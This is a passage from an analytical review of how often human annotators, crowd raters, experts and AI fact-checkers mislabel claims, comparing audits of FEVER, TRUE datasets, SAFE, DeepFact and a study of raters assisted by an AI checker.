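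All three students gave the same label to 685 facts. With only two labels available, they must have split two to one on the other 101, so any two students agreed on 91% of facts on average, the same as FActScore's annotators. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 of the splits and attributed 24% to annotation errors. Most of the others involved ambiguity or differences in strictness, such as whether *City of Men* is a TV series when a film has the same title. If one student erred in each of the mistaken splits, about 1% of all labels were clear mistakes, close to the estimate from FActScore's disagreements. Both estimates leave out errors that all the annotators shared.

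SAFE differed from the majority label on 122 of the 786 facts, or 16%. This figure can't be fairly compared with the students' results, because each student's vote helped decide the majority. A fairer test is how often the third student, or SAFE, differs from two students who agree. The third student differed on about 5% of those facts. The published totals give only a minimum for SAFE, which is nearly 8%. That minimum assumes that as many of SAFE's mismatches as possible fell on facts where the two students disagreed. By this measure, trained students with web access and more time did better than SAFE.

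This result has some of the same weaknesses as the SAFE study. Zhao and colleagues built a competing rater, BAFE, which matched the majority on 89% of facts, and they trained the students themselves. Shared training could have led the students to make the same mistakes. But the examples that Zhao and colleagues print are clearly SAFE's errors. SAFE rejected the claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations because the search extracts repeatedly gave the film's total of 50 nominations across all awards. It also rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it. In both cases, SAFE used short extracts that lacked the relevant information, much as some FActScore annotators read only one page.

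The result of comparing people with an AI rater depends as much on the rater's design as on which people are chosen. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, GPT-4o's agreement with the reference labels on long factual answers rose from 63% to 78% when only the prompt and the way the program read the model's answer changed.

The SAFE study is right that SAFE is much cheaper than FActScore's annotators and that, when SAFE and an annotator disagree about a biography, web evidence is more likely to support SAFE. The second finding is harder to extend beyond biographies because, as Song and colleagues point out, Wei and colleagues applied SAFE to questions on 38 topics but tested its accuracy only on FActScore's biographies. Even for biographies, a disagreement with SAFE is a good reason to re-check a human label but not enough to replace it.

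## How many labels are wrong in other fact-checking datasets?

Audits of other fact-checking datasets have found wrong labels at rates from under 2% to 21%. The rates differ partly because some annotators did better work than others, but much of the rest of the variation probably comes from differences in the task and in what the auditors counted as an error. Annotators for most of these datasets had an easier job than FActScore's, because they were given a passage and only had to decide whether it supported a statement. The main exception is FEVER, the oldest dataset covered here, whose annotators had to find the evidence themselves.

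### FEVER: missed evidence, but few wrong labels

For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), people wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered many of them, producing 185,445 claims, some true and some false. Trained annotators labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" and recorded the sentences they relied on. They were advised to spend no more than two to three minutes on each claim, while FActScore's annotators averaged 15 seconds.

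Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label the same 7,506 claims, with a Fleiss kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.68. They also checked 227 examples themselves and found 91.2% of them correct. Only four of the 227 labels (1.8%) were wrong, though with a sample this size the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4.5%. Most of the other faulty examples had the right label but too little evidence, and some of the claims were badly written.

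For the third check, expert annotators with no suggested time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence relevant to a claim. The experts' set included 95% of the sentences the ordinary annotators had chosen (precision), but the ordinary annotators had found only 72% of the experts' sentences (recall).

Whether a missed sentence changes the verdict depends on how many other sentences would also settle the claim. Suppose an annotator finds each relevant sentence with probability r, independently of the rest. If any one of k sentences can settle the claim, the chance of missing them all is (1 − r)^k. With r = 0.72, that is 28% for one sentence, 8% for two and 2% for three. Some claims need two sentences together. To check that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, an annotator needs one Wikipedia page that puts the riots in Los Angeles County and another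 that gives the county's rank. The chance of missing at least one is 1 − r², or 48%.

These figures are too pessimistic for FEVER, because most of the missed sentences were redundant. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, mostly film listings, and any one of them would have been enough to support the claim. Recall was probably well above 72% for claims with only one good piece of evidence.

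Missed evidence mostly makes annotators reject claims they should accept. When an annotator misses the only supporting sentence, the label changes from "supported" to "not enough information", which is a false rejection. Missing the only refuting sentence does less harm if the labels are just "supported" and "not supported", because the claim gets the same label either way. For a false acceptance, the annotator usually has to find a passage that seems to support the claim and miss the one that contradicts it.

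Thorne and colleagues examined 961 claims on which their automatic checker was scored as giving the wrong label or evidence. In 22% of these cases, the checker had found evidence that the annotators had not recorded, but the annotators' label was wrong in only 1.4%.

FEVER's low error rate also depends on which claims stayed in the dataset. While labeling, annotators flagged 6.6% of claims as too vague, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered", and Thorne and colleagues excluded these. They also told annotators to be cautious, so a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer was not enough to refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. With clear rules like this, some otherwise ambiguous claims have a correct label.

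### Separating label errors from ambiguous claims

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) counted the two separately in examples from 14 datasets. The task in each dataset is to decide whether a document supports a statement.

Before looking for errors, Seo and colleagues had a language model read each statement without its document and discard any that were too vague or subjective to check, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." This removed about 42% of the statements, but the share varied by dataset. In test samples of 100, the model discarded 85 statements from RAGTruth and six from Reveal. A second filter removed another 3% that nearly copied the document. The researchers then balanced the two labels, which left 1,749 examples.

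Four language models judged these examples, and in 40% of cases at least one model disagreed with the human label. Another model then checked whether each explanation for a disagreement covered the whole statement, matched the verdict it came with and was logically sound. Only the 344 examples that passed all three tests went to people.

Two of the researchers read each of the 344, along with the model's explanation, and judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. When both found nothing debatable, the original label counted as wrong if both judged the reasoning correct, and the model counted as wrong if both judged it incorrect. All other cases counted as ambiguous.

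The researchers spent about four minutes on each example, yet their answers matched in only 52.4% of cases in the first round. Ambiguity explains only part of this. In 106 cases, nearly a third of the total, both people saw nothing debatable but gave opposite answers on whether the model was right. At least one of them had either made a mistake or overlooked a debatable point. The researchers went back over these cases before settling the final counts:

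- 117 examples had the wrong label (6.7% of the 1,749).
- 159 were ambiguous (9.1%).
- 68 were model errors (3.9%).

Incomplete or indirect documents caused 38% of the ambiguity, and vague wording caused 30%. Another 20% came from statements that require outside knowledge, and 10% from rounding and numerical precision. In one case of vague wording, a news summary said the betting company Paddy Power had apologized for a tweet. According to the article, a spokesperson had said the tweet was a joke and "no offense was meant". Readers would disagree about whether that is an apology.

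OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each other on 85% of the cleaned-up examples but only 69% of the ambiguous ones. Some gap would appear anyway, because a model and a person had already disagreed on every ambiguous example.

### Which way were the labels wrong?

Seo and colleagues' counts before and after the audit show how the labels moved. These are six of the 14 datasets:

| Dataset | Supported | Not supported | Removed as ambiguous |
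|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 47 → 62 | 47 → 21 | 12 |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 50 → 57 | 50 → 29 | 14 |
| CoverBench (complex claims, some about tables) | 134 → 139 | 131 → 99 | 27 |
| Hover (claims that need several documents) | 150 → 148 | 150 → 133 | 19 |
| AggreFact-XSum (news summaries) | 50 → 42 | 50 → 49 | 9 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 45 → 42 | 45 → 47 | 1 |

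In AggreFact-CNN, at least 14 of the 47 rejections (30%) were wrong. The errors in SciFact leaned slightly the other way, with at least two more false acceptances than false rejections.

At least 69 of the 117 corrections across all 14 datasets must have fixed false rejections, changing the label from "not supported" to "supported". The published counts don't include the exact number, but this minimum follows from the number of supported examples, which rose by 21 even though some were removed as ambiguous.

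The ambiguous examples allow a tighter estimate. The model o1 classified about 86% of them as supported but scored only 9.4 out of 100 against their original labels, so most must originally have been labeled "not supported". These figures imply that roughly 72 to 89 of the 117 were false rejections. On that estimate, 8% to 10% of the original rejections were wrong, compared with 3% to 5% of the acceptances. The error rate for rejections is close to the 10% that Min and colleagues found when they re-checked 30 of FActScore's rejections.

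The figure for acceptances is the less reliable of the two, because nobody re-checked labels that all four models agreed with. Nearly half of the models' 68 confirmed errors came from missing a small detail in the statement, which an annotator could easily have missed too.

The audit may also have overturned some labels too easily. The reviewers saw a model's argument against the original label but no argument for it, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, though not to trust it fully. They didn't always agree with the model, and sided against it in 68 cases. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the full datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced the examples first. The share of ambiguous claims is probably higher in the original data, since the first filter was meant to remove them.

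### Higher error rates, even after a majority vote

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues hid more from their auditors and found more errors. The study, which appeared at a conference in 2025, covers four datasets from the TRUE collection. The researchers took 160 examples from each dataset and had GPT-4 and PaLM 2 judge every example using four differently worded prompts. They averaged the models' probabilities to get one label and a confidence level for each example. Two of the researchers then relabeled the examples where this label differed from the original, without seeing either label.

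Nahum and colleagues found the most errors in BEGIN, a set of chatbot replies based on Wikipedia passages, where 21.2% of labels were wrong. The rate was 16.9% in MNBM, which consists of news summaries, and 8.1% in VitaminC, which consists of claims about Wikipedia revisions. It was 6.2% in PAWS, which tests whether one sentence paraphrases another. Allowing for the small samples, they estimate that the error rates in the full datasets are at least 15.8%, 11.6%, 4.4% and 3.0%, respectively.

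The two highest rates are surprising because both datasets used the majority label from three trained annotators for each example. BEGIN's error rate is about 12 times FEVER's, even though its annotators agreed about as well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7, compared with FEVER's kappa of 0.68).

Some of these errors are beyond dispute, such as when a PAWS annotator accepted a paraphrase that changed a man's "twin" to his "twin father". Others are less clear, such as one from BEGIN. The passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the chatbot replied, "She is the nominee in 2016." The original annotators rejected this reply, but the auditors accepted it. Seo and colleagues would probably have discarded it before labeling, because the sentence alone doesn't identify "she". Nahum and colleagues had no separate category for ambiguous examples, so their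 error rates probably include some.

The auditors also made mistakes in their first answers. They agreed on 76% of the disputed examples at first and on 93% after discussing their differences. About 69% of the changes during that discussion went from "supported" to "not supported", mostly because one person had noticed an inconsistency that the other had missed. When annotators are given the passage, their most common error seems to be accepting an unsupported claim. Missing evidence in a search usually leads to the opposite error, rejecting a supported claim.

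Across the four datasets, 84 of 640 original labels were wrong. About 12% of rejections were wrong, compared with about 15% of acceptances. Wrong rejections, which should have been "supported", still made up 58% of the errors because nearly two thirds of the original labels were rejections. Seo and colleagues' results point in the opposite direction, so the two audits together don't show that annotators generally lean toward rejection.

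### Experts, crowd workers and models

Nahum and colleagues also had three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, label each of 400 examples. The workers needed a record of approved work but no training. Even after Nahum and colleagues threw out nearly half of the submissions for faults such as copied explanations, pairs of workers agreed on just 60.5% of labels, barely better than chance (kappa = 0.07). By majority vote, the workers accepted 76% of the examples, about twice the share that the original annotators had accepted. When all three workers accepted an example, the original and audited labels were both "not supported" 38% of the time.

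GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were far more consistent, each giving the same label under different prompts about 85% to 88% of the time. The models' combined answers had an F1 of 0.83 against the audited labels, up from 0.72 against the original labels.

This supports the claim in the study's title that language models are better than earlier scores suggested, but it doesn't show that they were better than the original annotators. The models disagreed with about 182 labels and were right about 84 of them. When they were over 95% confident, they were right in more than two thirds of the disagreements. If every label on which model and annotator agreed was correct, as the audit assumed, the original annotators were right on 87% of examples and the models on 85%. The models did much better than untrained crowd workers and about as well as a majority of trained ones.

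### DeepFact's audits of disputed labels

*DeepFact* reports similar audits of three datasets, using its own automatic checker to find disputed labels. On SciFact, where each claim comes with the abstract of a scientific paper, the checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. Auditors first judged whether the dataset's evidence supported its label. If it did, experts compared that evidence with the checker's without knowing which was which. On Factcheck-Bench, which contains claims from chatbot answers, the checker disagreed with 36 of 200 labels, and experts relabeled the disputed claims blind. On ExpertQA, it disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Experts often sided with the checker there too, but their verdicts are less certain because ExpertQA doesn't record the reasons for its labels.

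After the audits, the checker's estimated accuracy on SciFact was 94.7%, up from 84.6%, and its accuracy on Factcheck-Bench was 93.0%, up from 82.0%. This means the auditors stopped counting 19 of the 29 disputes on SciFact, and 22 of the 36 on Factcheck-Bench, as errors by the checker. The disputes they dropped made up 10% and 11% of all the labels tested.

These percentages include more than wrong labels. *DeepFact* groups the 41 disputes under "annotation divergence", which also covers claims that are ambiguous, subjective or impossible to check, and disputes that nobody could resolve because the dataset gave no reason for its label.

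These two audits also left out the claims on which annotators are most likely to miss evidence. The SciFact test excluded claims labeled as having too little information, and the Factcheck-Bench test excluded claims labeled "not supported", so refuted claims were its only negatives. The Factcheck-Bench test also counted partially supported claims as true, so a strict checker could agree with the annotator that a claim was only partially supported, mark it false, and disagree with the converted label.

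Seo and colleagues also audited SciFact, with quite different results. They set aside one of 90 examples as ambiguous, and the numbers of supported and unsupported examples changed by only two or three. One likely reason for the difference is that their models read only the document supplied, while *DeepFact*'s checker searched the web and could find papers that disagreed with the abstract.

### The error rates side by side

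| Dataset | Original labeller | Task | Error rate | How auditors established it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Trained annotators | Find Wikipedia evidence for a short claim | 1.8% wrong labels; 8.8% with any fault | Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples |
| Sample from 14 datasets | Varies by dataset | Compare a statement with a document | 6.7% wrong; another 9.1% ambiguous | Seo and colleagues reviewed 344 examples flagged by models |
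| BEGIN | Majority of three trained annotators | Compare a chatbot reply with a passage | 21.2% | Nahum and colleagues relabeled disputed examples blind |
| MNBM | Majority of three trained annotators | Compare a summary with a news article | 16.9% | Same audit |
| VitaminC | Mostly the people who wrote the claims | Compare a claim with Wikipedia sentences | 8.1% | Same audit |
| PAWS | Five annotators | Decide whether a sentence is a paraphrase | 6.2% | Same audit |
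| SciFact | Human annotators | Compare a scientific claim with an abstract | 10% wrong, ambiguous or unresolved | *DeepFact* audited 29 disputes |
| Factcheck-Bench | Human annotators | Check a claim from a chatbot answer | 11% wrong, ambiguous or unresolved | *DeepFact* audited 36 disputes |

An average of these rows would have no clear meaning. One row counts ambiguous claims separately, several others mix them in with errors, and FEVER leaves out claims that its annotators flagged as vague. Every row except FEVER's misses errors that the models shared with the annotators, which could make those rates too low, but any ambiguous claims they include push the rates up. Most of VitaminC's labels were set when people wrote each claim to be true or false, rather than by checking. BEGIN's and MNBM's rates measure the errors left after three annotators voted, so they are little help in estimating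 how often one annotator errs. An average would also count SciFact twice, since it is also one of the 14 datasets in the second row.

FEVER's task is the closest to that of a leaf judge who has to search for evidence on a single short claim. But its 1.8% figure comes from claims that people wrote to be checkable, with most of the vague ones removed. Claims split from an AI system's answer are often neither written to be checkable nor screened for vagueness.

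## How accurate are paid online raters, alone and with an AI assistant?

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind paid people online to check sentences from a chatbot's real answers and let them search the web freely. This is closer to everyday oversight than checking FEVER's human-written claims. A single rater gave the wrong verdict about a quarter of the time. When people checked only the sentences on which an AI rater was unsure, overall accuracy was slightly higher than the AI's alone. The team also gave raters an AI assistant, which clearly helped only when it showed evidence without a verdict. That benefit disappeared once the raters had more practice.

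### The raters and their task

The test set contains 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Raters saw the whole answer, so they could tell that "these elements" meant phosphorus and nitrogen.

Jain and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. They screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Each rater completed a short tutorial and had to pass a comprehension quiz. The 475 people in the first wave averaged 25 sentences an hour, or nearly two and a half minutes per sentence. That is far longer than FActScore's annotators spent per fact, though a sentence can contain several facts.

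Raters could call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. They could also answer that it needed no assessment or that they couldn't confidently assess it. The researchers reduced these answers to two labels, counting unsupported and disputed sentences as inaccurate, and compared them with a reference label. "Can't confidently assess" always counted as an error.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained for fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common verdict among these runs and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

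### How often they were right

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Single rater, first wave | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters, first wave | 80.6% |
| Single rater, later wave | 82.7% |
| Majority of raters, later wave | 85.8% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |

The first-wave majority combined about 5.5 ratings per sentence. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, so the real raters must often have been wrong about the same sentences. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the first-wave majority instead of 80.6% and doesn't explain the difference.

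Single raters in the later wave made nearly a third fewer errors. They came from the same pool but had more experience, from earlier waves and from other teams' fact-checking tasks. Practice is the most likely reason for the improvement, but the study didn't compare the same people's scores before and after, and weaker raters may have dropped out. The later raters may also have worked more slowly. The four groups in that wave averaged 13 sentences an hour, although three of them had an assistant's output to read as well.

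People from the same website did worse on some factual questions when they had to supply the answer themselves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that single raters correctly answered 58.5% of questions from FACTS Search, which tests answering questions through web search. They correctly answered 79.8% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions.

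### What the 75% figure measures

The reference labels also came from people. Each sentence's label was the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but they give no error rate. Majority labels from trained annotators can still be wrong, as Nahum and colleagues found with the BEGIN and MNBM datasets.

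Wrong reference labels change the measured accuracy in a predictable way if they are unrelated to the rater's own errors. Let a be the rater's true accuracy and g the share of reference labels that are wrong. With two possible labels, the same reasoning as for agreement between two annotators gives

measured accuracy = a(1 − g) + (1 − a)g.

If 5% of the reference labels were wrong, a single first-wave rater's true accuracy would be about 78%, rather than the measured 75.1%, and the AI's would be about 92%, rather than 87.7%. The gap is larger for the AI because more of its answers are correct, so wrong labels count more of them as errors. Under the same assumption, at most 12.3% of the reference labels could be wrong, because at that rate the AI's true accuracy would be 100%.

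But the errors may well be related, because the paid raters and the reference raters were all people searching the same web. They could have misread a sentence in the same way or stopped searching at the same misleading page. Shared mistakes would make the paid raters look more accurate than they were.

The rules also let careful raters reach opposite answers when a search turned up nothing. Raters were supposed to treat a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it, but they could also choose "unsupported", which the scoring converted to "inaccurate". This may have affected many ratings, because Song and colleagues' annotators often found claims inconclusive.

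Counting "can't confidently assess" as an error makes sense if every leaf judge has to give an answer, but it overstates how often people were mistaken. An admission of doubt also does less damage than a wrong verdict, because an overseer can send the claim to someone else. The paper doesn't report how many ratings were "can't confidently assess".

The 25% error rate also doesn't apply directly to atomic facts, because a sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate. One of the paper's example sentences claims both that strawberries are a source of vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of the recommended daily value. A rater who judged each claim correctly 87% of the time, with independent errors, would accept an accurate two-claim sentence only about 76% of the time. The error rate per claim is therefore probably below 25%, but this calculation doesn't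 work for inaccurate sentences, because a rater can correctly reject one for the wrong reason.

The results don't separate false acceptances from false rejections or give the share of sentences that were accurate, and this is their largest gap. If 80% were accurate, someone who accepted every sentence without reading it would score 80%, more than the average first-wave rater. The 75.1% figure alone therefore doesn't show how well people catch false sentences.

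### Sending people only the sentences the AI is unsure about

The AI rater was more accurate than people overall but less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of its runs agreed, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human majority for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time on the full set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

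The combined accuracy is a weighted average:

combined accuracy = w × h + (1 − w) × c,

where w is the share of sentences that people judge, h is their accuracy on those sentences, and c is the AI's accuracy on the rest. Here w is 280/1,918, or 14.6%, and h is 71.3%. The published totals imply that c is about 92%. People would have made matters worse on the sentences where the AI was confident, because their majority was right on only about 82% of them.

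The gain of 1.6 percentage points amounts to about 30 sentences. It was limited because people didn't check the sentences where the AI was confident, which accounted for more than half of its errors (about 125 of 236). Even if people had correctly judged all 280 sentences they did check, the combined accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

The gain may not carry over to new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold from among those that worked best on these 1,918 sentences, and they acknowledge that they didn't set it on separate data. A fairly wide range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI, which suggests the result isn't a fluke of one setting, but those results come from the same sentences.

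The other reason is that the sentences on which the AI has low confidence are probably a mix of difficult and debatable ones. If a sentence has two reasonable readings, the AI's runs are more likely to split. The human majority may then match the reference label more often because people tend to read the sentence the way the reference raters did. That would still be useful for predicting human judgments, but it wouldn't show that people are better at establishing facts.

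Later studies that set their routing rules on separate data found little or no gain. Xu and colleagues combined Prolific raters with the language model GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from general knowledge to detecting deception. The best combination was right on 69.3% of questions, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The raters could add less here because their majority answer was right on only 49.9% of questions. The study was also too small to detect such a small gain reliably.

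*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks on which people and AI were more evenly matched. Three-person majorities were right on 62.5% of 3,957 items, and the language model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy. But the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which of its errors people could correct. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and rater groups, the best rule for assigning items to a person or the AI in each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two.

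### Evidence helped, but verdicts misled

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues tested this risk by giving nine groups of raters different parts of the AI rater's output and a tenth group nothing. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident:

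| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

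The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. So raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts misjudged about 55% of the sentences it got wrong, up from 38.5% without help. They had read warnings that the assistant could be wrong. Adding the AI's confidence score didn't solve the problem, and raters also did significantly worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw only its overall verdict and confidence.

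Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy by about 15 points on the 60.5% of sentences where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 points on the rest. The net gain of 2.5 points was not statistically significant. The same display would help more on sentences where the AI is usually right, but the AI's own verdict is hard to beat on those. When people rated all the sentences in a later wave, assistance improved their accuracy, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone.

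Quoted evidence may have worked better because it could help raters even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. The quotations came word for word from web pages, and raters could follow the links. Search results alone didn't help, even though raters spent the most time on them, so the AI's selection of relevant passages seems to have mattered.

This is promising but not conclusive. Evidence was the only one of nine displays that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the displays had an effect, nine independent tests would still produce at least one result below the usual 0.05 cutoff about 37% of the time. Evidence also wasn't significantly better than most of the other displays. It caused no measurable harm when the AI was wrong, but the margin of error seems to be about eight points either way, so the data would also fit a true fall in accuracy of several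 points.

Paying for accuracy didn't stop raters from following the AI's mistakes. In separate groups, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. On sentences the AI got wrong, unassisted raters scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted raters with the same bonus. Among raters offered the bonus, those shown evidence were no longer significantly more accurate than unassisted raters (72.4% compared with 68.9%).

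Other ways of showing people AI answers have had similar problems. Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, with an explanation for each. The raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but the 5.3-point rise when it was wrong wasn't statistically significant.

Shi and colleagues found a clearer loss of independent judgment. They showed raters three possible answers in random order, without the AI's confidence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the majority verdict was correct 36.7% of the time without assistance and 20.6% with it. On 300 FACTS Search questions, overall accuracy was 26.3 points lower with assistance. The assistant had no web search for these questions, so it probably gave worse advice than a search-based one would have. It is also unclear whether the study assigned people to conditions at random,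 so differences between the groups could explain part of the drop.

Neither later study retested showing evidence without verdicts, so the case for doing so still rests on the earlier study by Jain and colleagues. Jain also led both later studies, and their less favorable results are some reassurance that the team wasn't just looking for positive ones.

### Did evidence or practice produce the 91.3%?

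The groups that tested the different displays were too small for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people, including some from earlier experiments. On the 280 sentences, single raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Adding the AI's verdicts on the other sentences brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, the study's best result. The earlier combination with unassisted raters had reached 89.3%, or about 38 fewer sentences judged correctly.

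That comparison probably overstates how much the evidence helped. The 89.3% came from the first wave, while many of the raters who produced the 91.3% may already have practiced the task. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this practice could have raised the result.

The later wave allows a fairer comparison, because practiced raters worked with and without assistance during the same period. These are the combined accuracies, again using the human majority for the 280 sentences:

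| What practiced raters saw | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The unassisted result is one point higher than the first wave's, and evidence added only 0.2 points, which wasn't a significant gain. Practice could therefore explain about half, perhaps more, of the apparent two-point benefit from evidence.

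The later results shouldn't be compared too closely with the 91.3%, because they rest on about 3.6 ratings per sentence instead of more than five. Shi and colleagues had this problem in their own data. On FACTS Search, their unassisted group at first seemed to do better than the assisted ones because leftover ratings had given it about seven votes per question, while the others had about three. Shi and colleagues removed the extra ratings before comparing the groups.

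In the later wave, showing practiced raters everything from the AI, including its confidence, clearly made them less accurate. On the 280 sentences, single raters who saw all of this were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those who saw nothing from the AI. They were still more accurate than the AI, which was right 60.5% of the time, so combining their verdicts with the AI's remained better than using the AI alone.

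## How accurate are specialists on claims in their own field?

Specialists also make many mistakes, at least on hard claims. In *DeepFact*, PhD students checked sentences from AI-written research reports on questions they had proposed, and got 60.8% of the hidden test claims right. Most of those claims contained planted errors, so the figure mainly measures how often the students caught errors. They did much better when they compared their earlier answers with an AI's verdict and evidence. But part of the improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again, and the AI also got stronger each round.

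### The experts and their task

Researchers from Duke University and Amazon studied whether experts can reliably check "deep research" reports, which AI systems write by searching the web and combining many sources. They recruited PhD students who had published as first author and reviewed papers in their own areas, which ranged from control theory to public health. Each student wrote six research questions. Three AI systems produced two reports each, and the student picked the one from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, three per student, so it seems to come from only five people.

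The researchers sampled about 40 sentences from each report, favoring those that were central to its argument or that an AI checker had flagged. The experts labeled each sentence as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. One faulty detail was enough to fail a sentence, and the experts had to judge it against the wider literature, even if the source cited in the report supported it. For example, according to one sentence in the benchmark, researchers had proposed a specialized model for judging long texts. The cited paper supported this, but the work it described had only used existing language models as judges, so the correct label was "contradictory". Finding this error required checking the original work as well as the cited paper.

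This is a much bigger job than checking an atomic fact against Wikipedia, and the experts had much more time for it. If two thirds of the project's about 400 expert-hours went on the first round of labeling, the same share as for the test set, each sentence took roughly 17 to 25 minutes.

The experts also had a reason to be careful, because the researchers told them that the batches contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

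### How the researchers made the hidden test claims

Of the 621 sentences in the test set, 143 were hidden test claims with known answers. The researchers made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence from a report. They modeled the errors on mistakes that AI systems had made in a pilot study, and three printed examples show how subtle they were:

- A sentence credited one finding about antibiotic resistance genes to a 2025 paper and another to a 2012 paper. The researchers swapped the two papers.
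- A report said that soil contains about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells. The researchers changed this to one in 300.
- A report said that grit was among the factors associated with better listening scores in a study of Duolingo learners, along with motivation and age. The altered sentence made grit the primary factor and said that motivation and age had little influence.

Planting an error is much easier than finding one, because the researchers only had to confirm that their change made the sentence wrong. In the second and third examples, the altered sentence also lacks the original's link. If the experts saw the sentence without the link, they had to find the source themselves.

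The other 23 test claims were true. The researchers chose sentences that cited a source and made a narrow statement, such as a specific statistic. A language model checked that the source supported each claim, and then a person confirmed it. These claims were probably easier to verify than most true sentences in the reports, which often draw on several sources.

About a month after the last round, the researchers showed the experts the test claims, explained how they had made them, and asked whether the labels were correct. The experts agreed in all but one of the 143 cases (99.3%). The labels are therefore probably correct, although people may be reluctant to dispute an error that someone has just pointed out to them.

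### What the 60.8% measures

The experts judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly. Answering "unsupported" every time would have got 120 right, or 84%, but the experts didn't know that most of the test claims were unsupported, so their lower score doesn't mean their judgment was useless. Most sentences in the reports themselves were sound. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the sentences in the test set were unsupported.

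The published figures don't separate false acceptances from false rejections, but the totals limit what each could have been. Let t be the share of the 23 true claims that the experts accepted and f the share of the 120 planted errors that they caught. Then

23t + 120f = 87.

The experts missed between 28% and 47% of the 120 planted errors. They caught 64 (53%) if they got every true claim right, and 87 (72.5%) if they got every true claim wrong. The true claims were relatively easy, so the share of errors missed was probably close to 47%.

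The same calculation shows how much the 60.8% depends on the mix of claims. The last column below estimates how accurate the experts would have been on a set of sentences of which 27% were unsupported, assuming that natural errors are as hard to spot as planted ones:

| True test claims accepted | Planted errors caught | Estimated accuracy if 27% of sentences are unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 23 of 23 | 53% | 87% |
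| 18 of 23 | 57.5% | 73% |
| 12 of 23 | 62.5% | 55% |

So the experts may have labeled well over 70% of ordinary report sentences correctly and still missed nearly half of the errors. The share of errors missed matters more for a leaf judge, whose job is to catch them.

These estimates assume that the researchers scored the experts on two labels, supported and unsupported. *DeepFact* says it merged "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into "unsupported" when scoring automatic checkers, but doesn't say whether it did so for the experts. If the experts had to match one of three labels exactly, an expert who called a planted error "inconclusive" could have been marked wrong without accepting the claim, and the experts would have missed fewer errors than the table implies. Two-label scoring seems more likely, because the researchers describe the test claims only as supported or unsupported.

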